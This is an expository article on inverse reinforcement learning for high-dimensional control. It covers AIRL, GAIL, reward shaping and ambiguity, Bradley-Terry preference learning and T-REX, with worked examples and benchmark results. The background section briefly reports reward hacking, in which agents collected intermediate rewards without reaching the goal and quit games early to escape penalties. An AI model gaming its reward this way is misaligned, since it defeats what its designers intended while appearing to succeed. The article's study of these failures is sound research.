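# Preference-based and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in high-dimensional control

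## Background on rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from evidence about what someone wants, usually recorded demonstrations by an expert. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. Two families of methods have extended IRL from small textbook problems to simulated robots and video games. Adversarial methods, chiefly adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learn the reward from demonstrations by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Preference-based methods learn it from judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better.

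### The task and its reward

Both families describe a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, dynamics that give the probability of each next state s′ after taking a in s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

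G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot that serves as a standard test. An action is a set of 17 joint torques, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. The *Humanoid* documentation in Gymnasium, a public library of test environments, gives the hand-written reward as 5 points for every step on which the robot is upright, plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. The stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over, but with these weights the robot would have to run at 4 metres per second for its speed to add as much reward as staying upright. The code has also had bugs. Before version 5 it gave the upright bonus even when the robot was no longer upright, and in version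 4 the contact penalty was always zero.

Forward speed is easy to measure, but other goals are much harder to write down as a reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, gives the example of "socially acceptable" behaviour. Even where success is clearly defined, a reward that arrives only on success may be too rare to learn from. Designers then add intermediate rewards for things that usually accompany success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward hacking that tends to follow. Agents have collected the intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and have quit games early to escape negative ones.

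IRL replaces the hand-written reward with an inferred one. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Plain imitation learning only copies the behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as learning "how" an expert acts versus learning "why". An inferred objective is useful in practice because it may still apply when the robot's body or surroundings change and the copied movements no longer work.

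### Why behaviour underdetermines the reward

IRL is ill-posed, meaning that many different reward functions fit the data equally well. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a reward of zero everywhere the most trivial example of this ambiguity. Every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, so any set of demonstrations is consistent with that reward.

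Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards with the same optimal policy, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows. Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Summing the discounted extra terms along a trajectory cancels each γΦ(s′) against the −Φ(s) of the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (If the trajectory ends, Φ must be zero at the terminal state.) Policies don't affect the starting state, so their returns all change by the same amount and their order stays the same. The paper also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best.

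Shaping can help engineers speed up learning, but for IRL it means that no number of optimal demonstrations can separate the true reward from its shaped versions, which can look very different from it. In a corridor of two cells, A and B, with a goal beyond B, a true reward of 1 for entering the goal, and γ = 0.9, the best achievable return is 1 from B and 0.9 from A. Using these returns as the potential gives a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for stepping from A to B and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for stepping from B into the goal. The shaped reward therefore gives nothing for reaching the goal and only penalizes actions the expert would not take. Bumping into the wall at A gives −0.09, and going back from B to A gives −0.19.

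This does no harm in the original corridor, but it can if the learned reward depends on the state and the button pressed, and someone swaps the two buttons. Pressing "right" at A then bumps the agent into the wall but still scores 0 and is better than every alternative, so a policy trained on this reward stays at A forever. Fu and colleagues point out more generally that a shaped reward that encodes one set of dynamics may not give the right policy under another.

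Real experts are not perfectly optimal, and IRL methods commonly assume a maximum-entropy expert, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely but no action is impossible. The ambiguity survives. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the full family of rewards that fit such an expert's policy π. Leaving out the time index, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

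for any function ν of the state. Setting ν to zero gives r = log π(a|s), a reward for doing whatever the expert was likely to do. It fits perfectly and contains nothing about the goal that the policy did not already contain.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that demonstrations from a strictly optimal expert leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the expert never visits, except that it must not make leaving the expert's path attractive. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for maximum-entropy experts, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the whole set of feasible rewards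 and proves that this set shrinks as demonstrations from several imperfect experts are added.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task. In most of these experiments, the expert is a trained policy rather than a person. Fu and colleagues trained a policy on the benchmark's own reward, recorded its trajectories, and hid that reward from the IRL algorithm. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, made their demonstrations the same way. This approach makes the experiments easier to run and gives them a ground-truth reward to score against, but such experts are far more consistent than most human ones.

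The adversarial training loop starts from a fixed set of demonstrations and a random policy. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the policy to collect new trajectories, trains a classifier (the discriminator) to distinguish them from the expert's, converts the discriminator's output into a reward, and improves the policy on that reward. As the policy comes to resemble the expert, the two sets of trajectories become harder to distinguish. AIRL structures the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it after training.

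A comparison is a judgement that one trajectory, or a short segment of one, is better than another. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual loop: sample pairs from the policy's recent behaviour and ask someone to compare them, fit a reward function to all the comparisons so far, and train the policy on that function. The fitting step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the segment with the higher return is more likely to be chosen as the gap in return grows. Some methods instead fit a reward once, to a fixed set of ranked trajectories, and then optimise a policy on it.

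Comparisons can rule out some of these ambiguities. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) notes that a strict ranking excludes the all-zero reward, under which everything would tie. Comparing segments can also expose shaping. The shaping terms cancel over a whole trajectory, but in a segment they leave a remainder that depends on the start and end states, and this remainder can affect which segment has the higher return. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite data, segment comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine the reward on every transition that can occur. Comparisons of whole trajectories leave some shaping undetermined.

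This works because the judgements are noisy. How often a judge picks the worse segment indicates how much worse it is, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only an order, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. The theorem requires endless repeated judgements of every pair, including single transitions against empty segments, by judges whose errors follow the assumed formula exactly. It therefore shows what comparisons could establish in principle, but gives little indication of what a few hundred can establish in practice.

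### Overlapping names

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later as another name for much the same idea, and researchers now cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as a founding work of RLHF, although it used the older term. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category because it also includes corrections, numerical scores and natural language. Usage is still unsettled, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two terms as "preference-based RLHF". In work on language models, RLHF has also become associated with keeping the policy close to a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RLHF as a three-part system whose last part optimises the policy under this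 constraint, which the basic loop for control does not include.

Sources disagree on whether learning from comparisons counts as IRL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it because it does not aim to rationalise observed behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) uses the term in its title and fits its reward to ranked demonstrations. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hedge by writing "Preference-based (inverse) Reinforcement Learning". The survey's distinction is fair, but it concerns the source of the evidence. Both kinds of method output a reward function whose quality has to be assessed. Here, preference-based IRL means fitting a reward function to comparisons or rankings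 and then training a policy on it.

A more consequential confusion is treating generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) as IRL. GAIL has the same loop as AIRL, and *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) treats adversarial learning and IRL as sharing one task. But Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to learn a policy directly, "bypassing any intermediate IRL step", and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify it as imitation. The reason is that GAIL succeeds when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert. Fu and colleagues note that the discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A constant reward is no more useful than the all-zero one, so a good GAIL score is evidence about imitation rather than reward recovery.

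### What "high-dimensional" means

In papers on continuous control, "high-dimensional" usually refers to simulated robots such as Humanoid and the four-legged Ant. Humanoid is most often said to have 376 state dimensions, as in an older version of the Gymnasium documentation. The current version has 348, because the developers removed 28 numbers that were always zero. Only 45 of the 348 are positions and velocities of the robot's joints and torso. The rest are mostly inertias, velocities and forces for individual body parts, many of which can be calculated from those 45.

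An Atari state is 75 times as large as a Humanoid state. After standard preprocessing, it consists of four screens of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Tucker and colleagues, who made this comparison, add that the count overstates the difficulty in one way, because a few coordinates and velocities, together with the score, describe everything that matters in Pong. They also note that rewards in robot tasks tend to vary smoothly with speed or distance, while in a shooting game a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. A result on Humanoid is thus weak evidence about Atari, even though papers call both high-dimensional.

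### Three tests of success

Papers in this field measure success in three different ways, and often without saying which claim the measurement supports.

The most common way to evaluate a learned reward is the joint return, used by Tucker and colleagues, which scores the policy trained alongside the learned reward with the ground-truth reward. This is useful to someone who wants a working controller, but the learned reward changes throughout training, so its final version may have contributed little to the result.

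A stricter test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy with the ground-truth reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed that earlier work had mainly reported the returns of policies trained jointly with the reward, and found that some preference-based rewards could not be used to train a new policy. The result can also depend on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal performance after retraining in simulators for traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task fell when training ran for many more steps than the reward learning had used. Fu and colleagues made the test harder by retraining in an environment with different dynamics.

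The last test is whether the learned reward agrees with the ground truth. Comparing their values directly is misleading because, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, rewards with quite different values can share an optimal policy. Close agreement can also mislead if the check covers too few situations. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network trained directly on the true reward matched it closely on the training transitions, but it relied on a different rule and gave significantly different values elsewhere.

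The shaped reward from the corridor would pass the first two tests but fail the third, because it gives 0 for entering the goal, while the true reward gives 1. If the buttons were swapped, it would also fail the retraining test.

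## The case for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

One advantage of learning from demonstrations is how much information each one contains. A full Humanoid episode records 1,000 decisions of 17 torques each, while a comparison records one choice between two options. The demonstration gives an action for every situation the expert met, so the learner doesn't have to work out which of a thousand steps made the result good. Nobody has to judge the learner's attempts, and the recordings may already exist. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a non-adversarial IRL system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million recorded trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

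Behavioural cloning, the simplest use of demonstrations, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that a small mistake takes the policy slightly outside the recorded states, where another mistake is more likely, so the errors compound. Adversarial methods run the policy during training, so the training data include the states that its mistakes lead to.

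Ho and Ermon designed GAIL because they thought that recovering a reward first and then training on it "is indirect and can be slow". Fu and colleagues wanted to extract a reward from much the same training loop without losing GAIL's performance, and they wanted a reward that would still work after the robot or its surroundings changed.

### Maximum-entropy IRL and the partition function

AIRL assumes a maximum-entropy expert, for whom a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its return rises. Let r_θ be a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let G_θ(τ) be the sum of these rewards along a trajectory τ, without discounting. If the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory is

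p_θ(τ) = exp(G_θ(τ)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(G_θ(τ)) over every possible trajectory. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Random dynamics add the transition probabilities to the formula.

IRL then becomes the maximum-likelihood problem of finding the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The objective is the average of G_θ(τ) over the demonstrations, minus log Z. Raising the reward of every trajectory equally does not improve it, because log Z rises by the same amount. The gradient is the average of ∇G_θ(τ) over the expert's trajectories minus its average over trajectories drawn from the current model. Each update therefore raises the reward of the expert's trajectories and lowers the reward of those that are likely under the model.

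The assumption about the expert is a simplification. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) object that it makes the expert's choices similarly random in every state, whereas a taxi driver may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others.

Calculating Z is a greater practical difficulty. The first applications calculated it exactly by dynamic programming, which requires known dynamics and a state set small enough to enumerate. Exact calculation is infeasible for Humanoid, where an episode would have 2^17,000 possible action sequences even if each torque had only two settings.

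The alternative is to estimate Z from samples. If a sampler q produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), the average of exp(G_θ(τ))/q(τ) over its samples converges to Z as the number of samples grows. This technique, called importance sampling, works well only with a good sampler. Suppose there are ten possible trajectories, one with exp(G) = 91 and nine with exp(G) = 1, so Z is 100. If a sampler picks the good trajectory once in a thousand tries and otherwise picks evenly among the others, a single sample will almost always give an estimate of about 9 and will rarely give one of 91,000. The long-run average is correct, but the estimate from a few dozen samples will usually be too low by a factor of about eleven. If a sampler instead picks the good trajectory 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, every sample gives an estimate of exactly 100.

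That ideal sampler picks trajectories in proportion to exp(G), which is how a maximum-entropy expert would behave under the current reward. Training a policy on that reward therefore also improves the estimate of Z. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) alternates between updating the reward using trajectories from the policy and updating the policy to maximise its return plus its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Early in training the policy rarely produces good trajectories, so the method adds the demonstrations to the sample.

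### A classifier for whole trajectories

Finn and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a particular generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q). An ordinary GAN has to learn this whole ratio because nobody can calculate q. When the generator is a policy, however, its action probabilities are available at every step. Finn and colleagues therefore inserted q into the formula and left only p to be learned, using the maximum-entropy model for it:

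D(τ) = (exp(G_θ(τ))/Z) / (exp(G_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Here Z is also a trainable parameter. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's classification loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, based on an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. At that value, the classification loss and the maximum-entropy IRL objective have the same gradient with respect to θ, so training the classifier is a way of doing maximum-likelihood IRL. The generator's loss also matches the policy objective of guided cost learning, up to a constant.

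If the policy's probabilities are available, one could also fit the policy directly to the demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues object that a policy too simple to represent all of the expert's behaviour will then spread its probability over everything the expert did and much that lies in between. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, such a policy may steer into the obstacle. An adversarially trained policy tends instead to reproduce some of the expert's behaviours well and drop others.

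The 2016 paper was theoretical. Fu and colleagues implemented its algorithm, which they named GAN-GCL, and found that it learned very poorly. A trajectory's log-odds sum contributions from every step, so the estimates have high variance. The classifier also overfits easily, because 50 demonstrations provide only 50 positive examples. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that runs in a flat plane, GAN-GCL scored −670.7 while GAIL scored 1642.8 with the same number of samples.

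### Scoring one step at a time

AIRL replaces the trajectory classifier with one for single steps. The log-odds of the trajectory classifier are a sum of terms r_θ(s, a) − log π(a|s), one for each step, plus a constant. AIRL takes one such term, writes f for the learned part, and uses it to define

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Every step of every demonstration is now a training example. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) notes that this formula does not follow exactly from the trajectory version, because a true single-step classifier would have to account for all the times and histories that could have produced the step. The formula is justified because training still works in the right direction. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient equals the maximum-entropy IRL gradient when the policy is optimal for the current f.

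The policy receives the discriminator's log-odds as its reward:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

Over a trajectory, the f terms sum to a return and the −log π terms add an entropy bonus, so the policy objective is the same as before.

Suppose the policy chooses an action with probability 0.25 and f = log 0.5 for that action. Then D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the discriminator's odds are two to one that the step came from the expert. The policy's reward is log(2/3) − log(1/3) = log 2, or about 0.69, which makes it choose the action more often. With f unchanged, the reward falls to zero when the action's probability reaches 0.5. If the probability rises further to 0.8, D falls to 0.38 and the reward to −0.47.

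Training has converged when the policy matches the expert's policy π_E and the discriminator cannot do better than D = 1/2. The formula then requires exp(f) to equal π_E(a|s), so that

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state before the choice. Both include the entropy bonus. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). GAIL's discriminator retains nothing useful at this point, but AIRL's f still encodes the expert's preferences because the policy is a separate term in the formula.

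The advantage is enough for imitation, but it is the same log π reward as before, which only encourages the actions the expert was likely to take. An action can have a high advantage because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to valuable states, and which states it leads to depends on the dynamics. Fu and colleagues describe a reward that depends on the dynamics in this way as entangled.

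Fu and colleagues also report that the final reward can be difficult to optimise from scratch, even when the dynamics stay the same. The discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy, so the reward can lose information about earlier, worse policies. To reduce this problem, they kept policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as negative examples.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

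To get a reward that transfers, AIRL splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of reward shaping. With deterministic dynamics and a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form:

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

One solution is therefore g = r and h = V, where r is the reward and V is the value function, which depends on the dynamics. After training, the user discards h and trains new policies on g.

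This works only if there are no other solutions with a substantially different g. To check, write any other solution as g = r + δ and h = V + Δ. Setting the two formulas equal leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible transition. If the agent can go from s to either x or y, then Δ(x) and Δ(y) must be equal. If pairs like this link all the states together, Δ is the same number c everywhere, and g = r + (1 − γ)c. AIRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant. Adding a constant to every step does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, although it can where the agent is able to end an episode early.

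Fu and colleagues call the linking condition decomposability. They note that adding the option of staying put to a system in which every state remains reachable satisfies the condition, and that all the environments in their experiments meet it.

A three-state example shows how a reward that fits the demonstrations can fail when the dynamics change. From S the agent moves to A or B, then returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, with no discounting. Adding 2 to the reward in S and subtracting 2 from the rewards in A and B leaves the total for each round trip unchanged, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If the agent then becomes able to stay in S, under the altered reward it stays there forever, collecting 2 per step, and never visits A.

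Two theorems connect this to transfer. Fu and colleagues define a disentangled reward as one that gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. According to the first theorem, a state-only reward found by IRL is disentangled for all dynamics if it produces the optimal policy in the training dynamics, those dynamics are decomposable, and the true reward also depends only on the state. The second theorem is a converse, that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

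The corridor with swapped buttons illustrates the converse: a reward attached to an action can mislead once that action leads somewhere else.

The result that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant requires stronger assumptions than the transfer theorem does. The dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach the optimum. Kang finds that each condition is necessary. If g may depend on the action, any h can be paired with a g that fits perfectly. If the dynamics are random, the advantage is an average over possible next states, while h(s′) depends on the one that occurred, so an exact match may be impossible. Even a match on average can leave the reward ambiguous. States that never appear in the data are also unconstrained.

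Simulated robots usually have deterministic dynamics, so that condition is often easy to meet. The state-only condition is more of a problem for control. Humanoid's reward penalizes large torques, which are actions, and *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) points out that such penalties are common in locomotion tasks.

### The 2017 experiments

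Fu and colleagues first tested reward recovery on small problems where they could inspect the learned reward. Each problem had 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions, with a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, apart from a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. They then changed the transitions and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward was optimal, while the one from the state-action reward did little better than acting at random.

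The next test was a maze in which a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during reward learning and on the right during the transfer test, so a learner that had only memorised the path would run into the wall. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. GAIL's policy scored −29.9, and policies trained on GAN-GCL's rewards scored about −40 (higher is better).

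The hardest transfer test used Ant, the four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy. The original ant ran sideways, a gait that no longer worked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn towards its destination and crawl with its hind legs. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. The transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8, and both versions of GAN-GCL scored about −44.

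This is good evidence that the reward contained something about moving forwards that the original movements did not. It is weaker evidence that AIRL had recovered the reward, since the new policy achieved only 41% of the ground-truth policy's score. The comparison with GAIL also favours AIRL, because the GAIL policy had no chance to train in the new body. (GAIL gives no reward to train on, which is the point of the comparison, but a fixed policy for four legs was never likely to work with two.)

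Parts of the setup may also have helped. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g, which suits a task where the goal is forward speed and the state includes velocity. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ant in the transfer test had two shrunken legs and two enlarged ones, and these particular lengths may have made relearning easier. That paper's own variant of AIRL failed to relearn the task.

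Finally, Fu and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary imitation, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment. The scores are averages over five runs, on the benchmark's own reward:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
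| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

In these experiments, AIRL with a state-action reward roughly matched GAIL at imitation, which answers the objection that IRL must be less efficient than direct imitation. However, only the state-only version learned a reward that transferred, and it scored less than half as much as the state-action version on Half-Cheetah.

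Qureshi and colleagues repeated both kinds of test, with 20 demonstrations for imitation, and found the same trade-off, but larger. State-only AIRL scored 121.1 on Half-Cheetah, against 1826.3 for the state-action version. On an ant with two disabled legs, the state-only version did better, scoring 175.5 against 46.1. Its score was again 41% of that of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) leaves AIRL out of its robot results because training was unstable, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that transfer depends on which algorithm trains the policy during reward learning.

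### Allowing rewards to depend on actions

Qureshi and colleagues attributed the poor score of the ant trained with a state-only reward to the missing torque penalty. The ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. They proposed empowerment-regularised AIRL, which lets the reward depend on the action and uses a different shaping term to keep the reward transferable.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects the state it reaches next. An ant standing with its legs free would have more empowerment than one lying on its back. The algorithm estimates empowerment using an inverse model, a network that predicts which action led from s to s′. If the actions are easy to infer from their results, the agent has a lot of control. The estimate Φ(s) replaces h in the discriminator. Because Φ has its own training objective, it cannot be fitted solely to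 separate the expert from the policy. The policy's objective also includes an empowerment term, which encourages the policy to reach states with more options instead of settling too early into a narrow imitation of the expert.

On the disabled ant, this method scored 348.4, or 81% of the 432.7 that a policy trained on the ground-truth reward achieved. In the shifted maze it scored −7.0, compared with −8.1 for state-only AIRL and −5.0 for the ground-truth reward. It also imitated about as well as state-action AIRL, scoring 1870.1 on Half-Cheetah. These are the best results here for a reward that works for both imitation and transfer.

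These results have less theoretical support, however. Φ need not equal the expert's value function, so some shaping can remain in the learned reward. By the converse theorem, a reward that depends on actions cannot be safe under all dynamics. The experiments show that the learned reward still worked after two particular changes in dynamics.

Another way to allow action-dependent rewards is to fix some of the values in advance. Economists call this an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that applied AIRL to readers of serialised fiction, using the chapter text as the state. A reader can always stop, and the study set both the reward for stopping and the value of having stopped to zero. This determines the shaping function, and the reward for reading on then follows by substitution. The approach handles very high-dimensional states, but it needs an action whose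 reward is known. Such an action is harder to find for a running robot, which acts through joint torques, than for a reader, for whom zero is a natural reward for stopping.

### Why the discriminator might scale

The imitation results suggest that adversarial methods can cope with large state spaces, and recent work in econometrics offers an explanation. A traditional way to fit a simulation to data is to choose some statistics, such as average speed or average stride length, and adjust the simulation until its statistics match the real ones. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward works similarly. At the best fit, the policy and the expert have the same average for every feature in the reward. But someone has to choose the features, and it is hard to know which of Humanoid's 348 state dimensions, or combinations of them, will matter.

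A discriminator selects which statistics to match. It is trained to find whatever best separates the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and once the policy has corrected that difference, it shifts to another. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) calls the discriminator in this role an "adaptive test function". Rawat and Rust call it "an optimal moment selector" (a moment here is a statistic to match) and say this is why adversarial IRL scales to high dimensions.

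The argument rests on a theorem in Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot's *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (2020). If the model is correct and the discriminator is flexible enough, adversarial estimation is as precise in large samples as any standard estimator can be. If the model is wrong, the estimates still converge at the usual rate as the data grow. Kaji and colleagues tested the method on a model of how elderly people save.

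The theorem suggests that AIRL should work on robots but does not prove it, because it describes the solution of the game between generator and discriminator without guaranteeing that alternating updates of two neural networks will find it. The theorem also explains how the policy comes to match the expert's behaviour, which GAIL's policy does too, but even a perfect match does not determine which reward produced that behaviour. The argument therefore accounts for AIRL's imitation scores much better than for its success with the disabled ant.

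## The case for learning rewards from comparisons

AIRL treats the demonstrations as good examples of the task. If the demonstrator walks slowly, the reward that best fits the demonstrations makes slow walking look close to optimal, and a policy trained on that reward will walk slowly too. But people who do a task badly can often tell a better attempt from a worse one, and preference-based IRL learns from those judgements.

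Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, fits a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher returns. Suppose three recordings show a robot covering 1, 2 and 3 metres before it falls, and someone ranks the longer walks higher. A policy that imitates the recordings would cover about 3 metres at best. A reward for distance fits the ranking and also gives a 30-metre walk a higher return than any recording, so a policy trained on it can go further than the demonstrator did.

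However, the ranking does not prove that distance was the aim. If the robot that went furthest also stayed upright longest, a reward for staying upright explains the ranking just as well, and a policy trained on that reward may stand still. *SPLASH!* (2025) qualifies its claim, saying that learning from ranked demonstrations should recover a poor demonstrator's true intentions "in theory".

Rankings also simplify the computation. AIRL's classifier needs new trajectories from the policy at every iteration, but with rankings, fitting the reward is ordinary binary classification on a fixed dataset. This requires no policy or access to the environment, and the recordings need not include the demonstrator's actions. An engineer can hold out some comparisons and check how well the reward predicts them before training any policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*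 (2026) collects comparisons of imagined trajectories, so producing the trajectories doesn't require the environment either, although its simulated judge used the ground-truth reward.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The maximum-entropy model behind AIRL makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same rule to a choice between two segments. If G₁ and G₂ are the sums of the learned rewards along the segments, usually without discounting, the probability that a judge prefers segment 1 is

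P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

The denominator has only two terms, so it can be computed exactly, whereas AIRL's partition function sums over every possible trajectory and has to be estimated by sampling. Fitting the reward means choosing the parameters θ that make the observed judgements most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P(preferred segment) over all comparisons.

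If the reward network predicts returns of 2 and 1, the model gives the first segment a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the judge preferred that segment and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the judge preferred the other. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the difference in returns is the probability the model gave to the segment the judge did not prefer, which is 0.269 when the judge agrees with the prediction. Training therefore raises the rewards along the preferred segment and lowers them along the other, with the largest changes where the model was most wrong. Once the predicted gap reaches 4, a comparison that the model predicts correctly has a gradient of only 0.018 and hardly affects the fit.

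This loss has changed little. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents it as the standard framework for learning rewards from preferences.

The scale of the reward represents how consistent the judge is. Multiplying both returns by four keeps their order but raises the predicted agreement from 73% to 98%. Experiments with simulated judges therefore require a choice of scale, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* sets it so that the average preference probability is 0.9.

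### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula depends only on the difference G₁ − G₂. Adding 3 to the reward of every step adds 150 to the return of every 50-step segment, so the difference does not change. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward, however many are collected.

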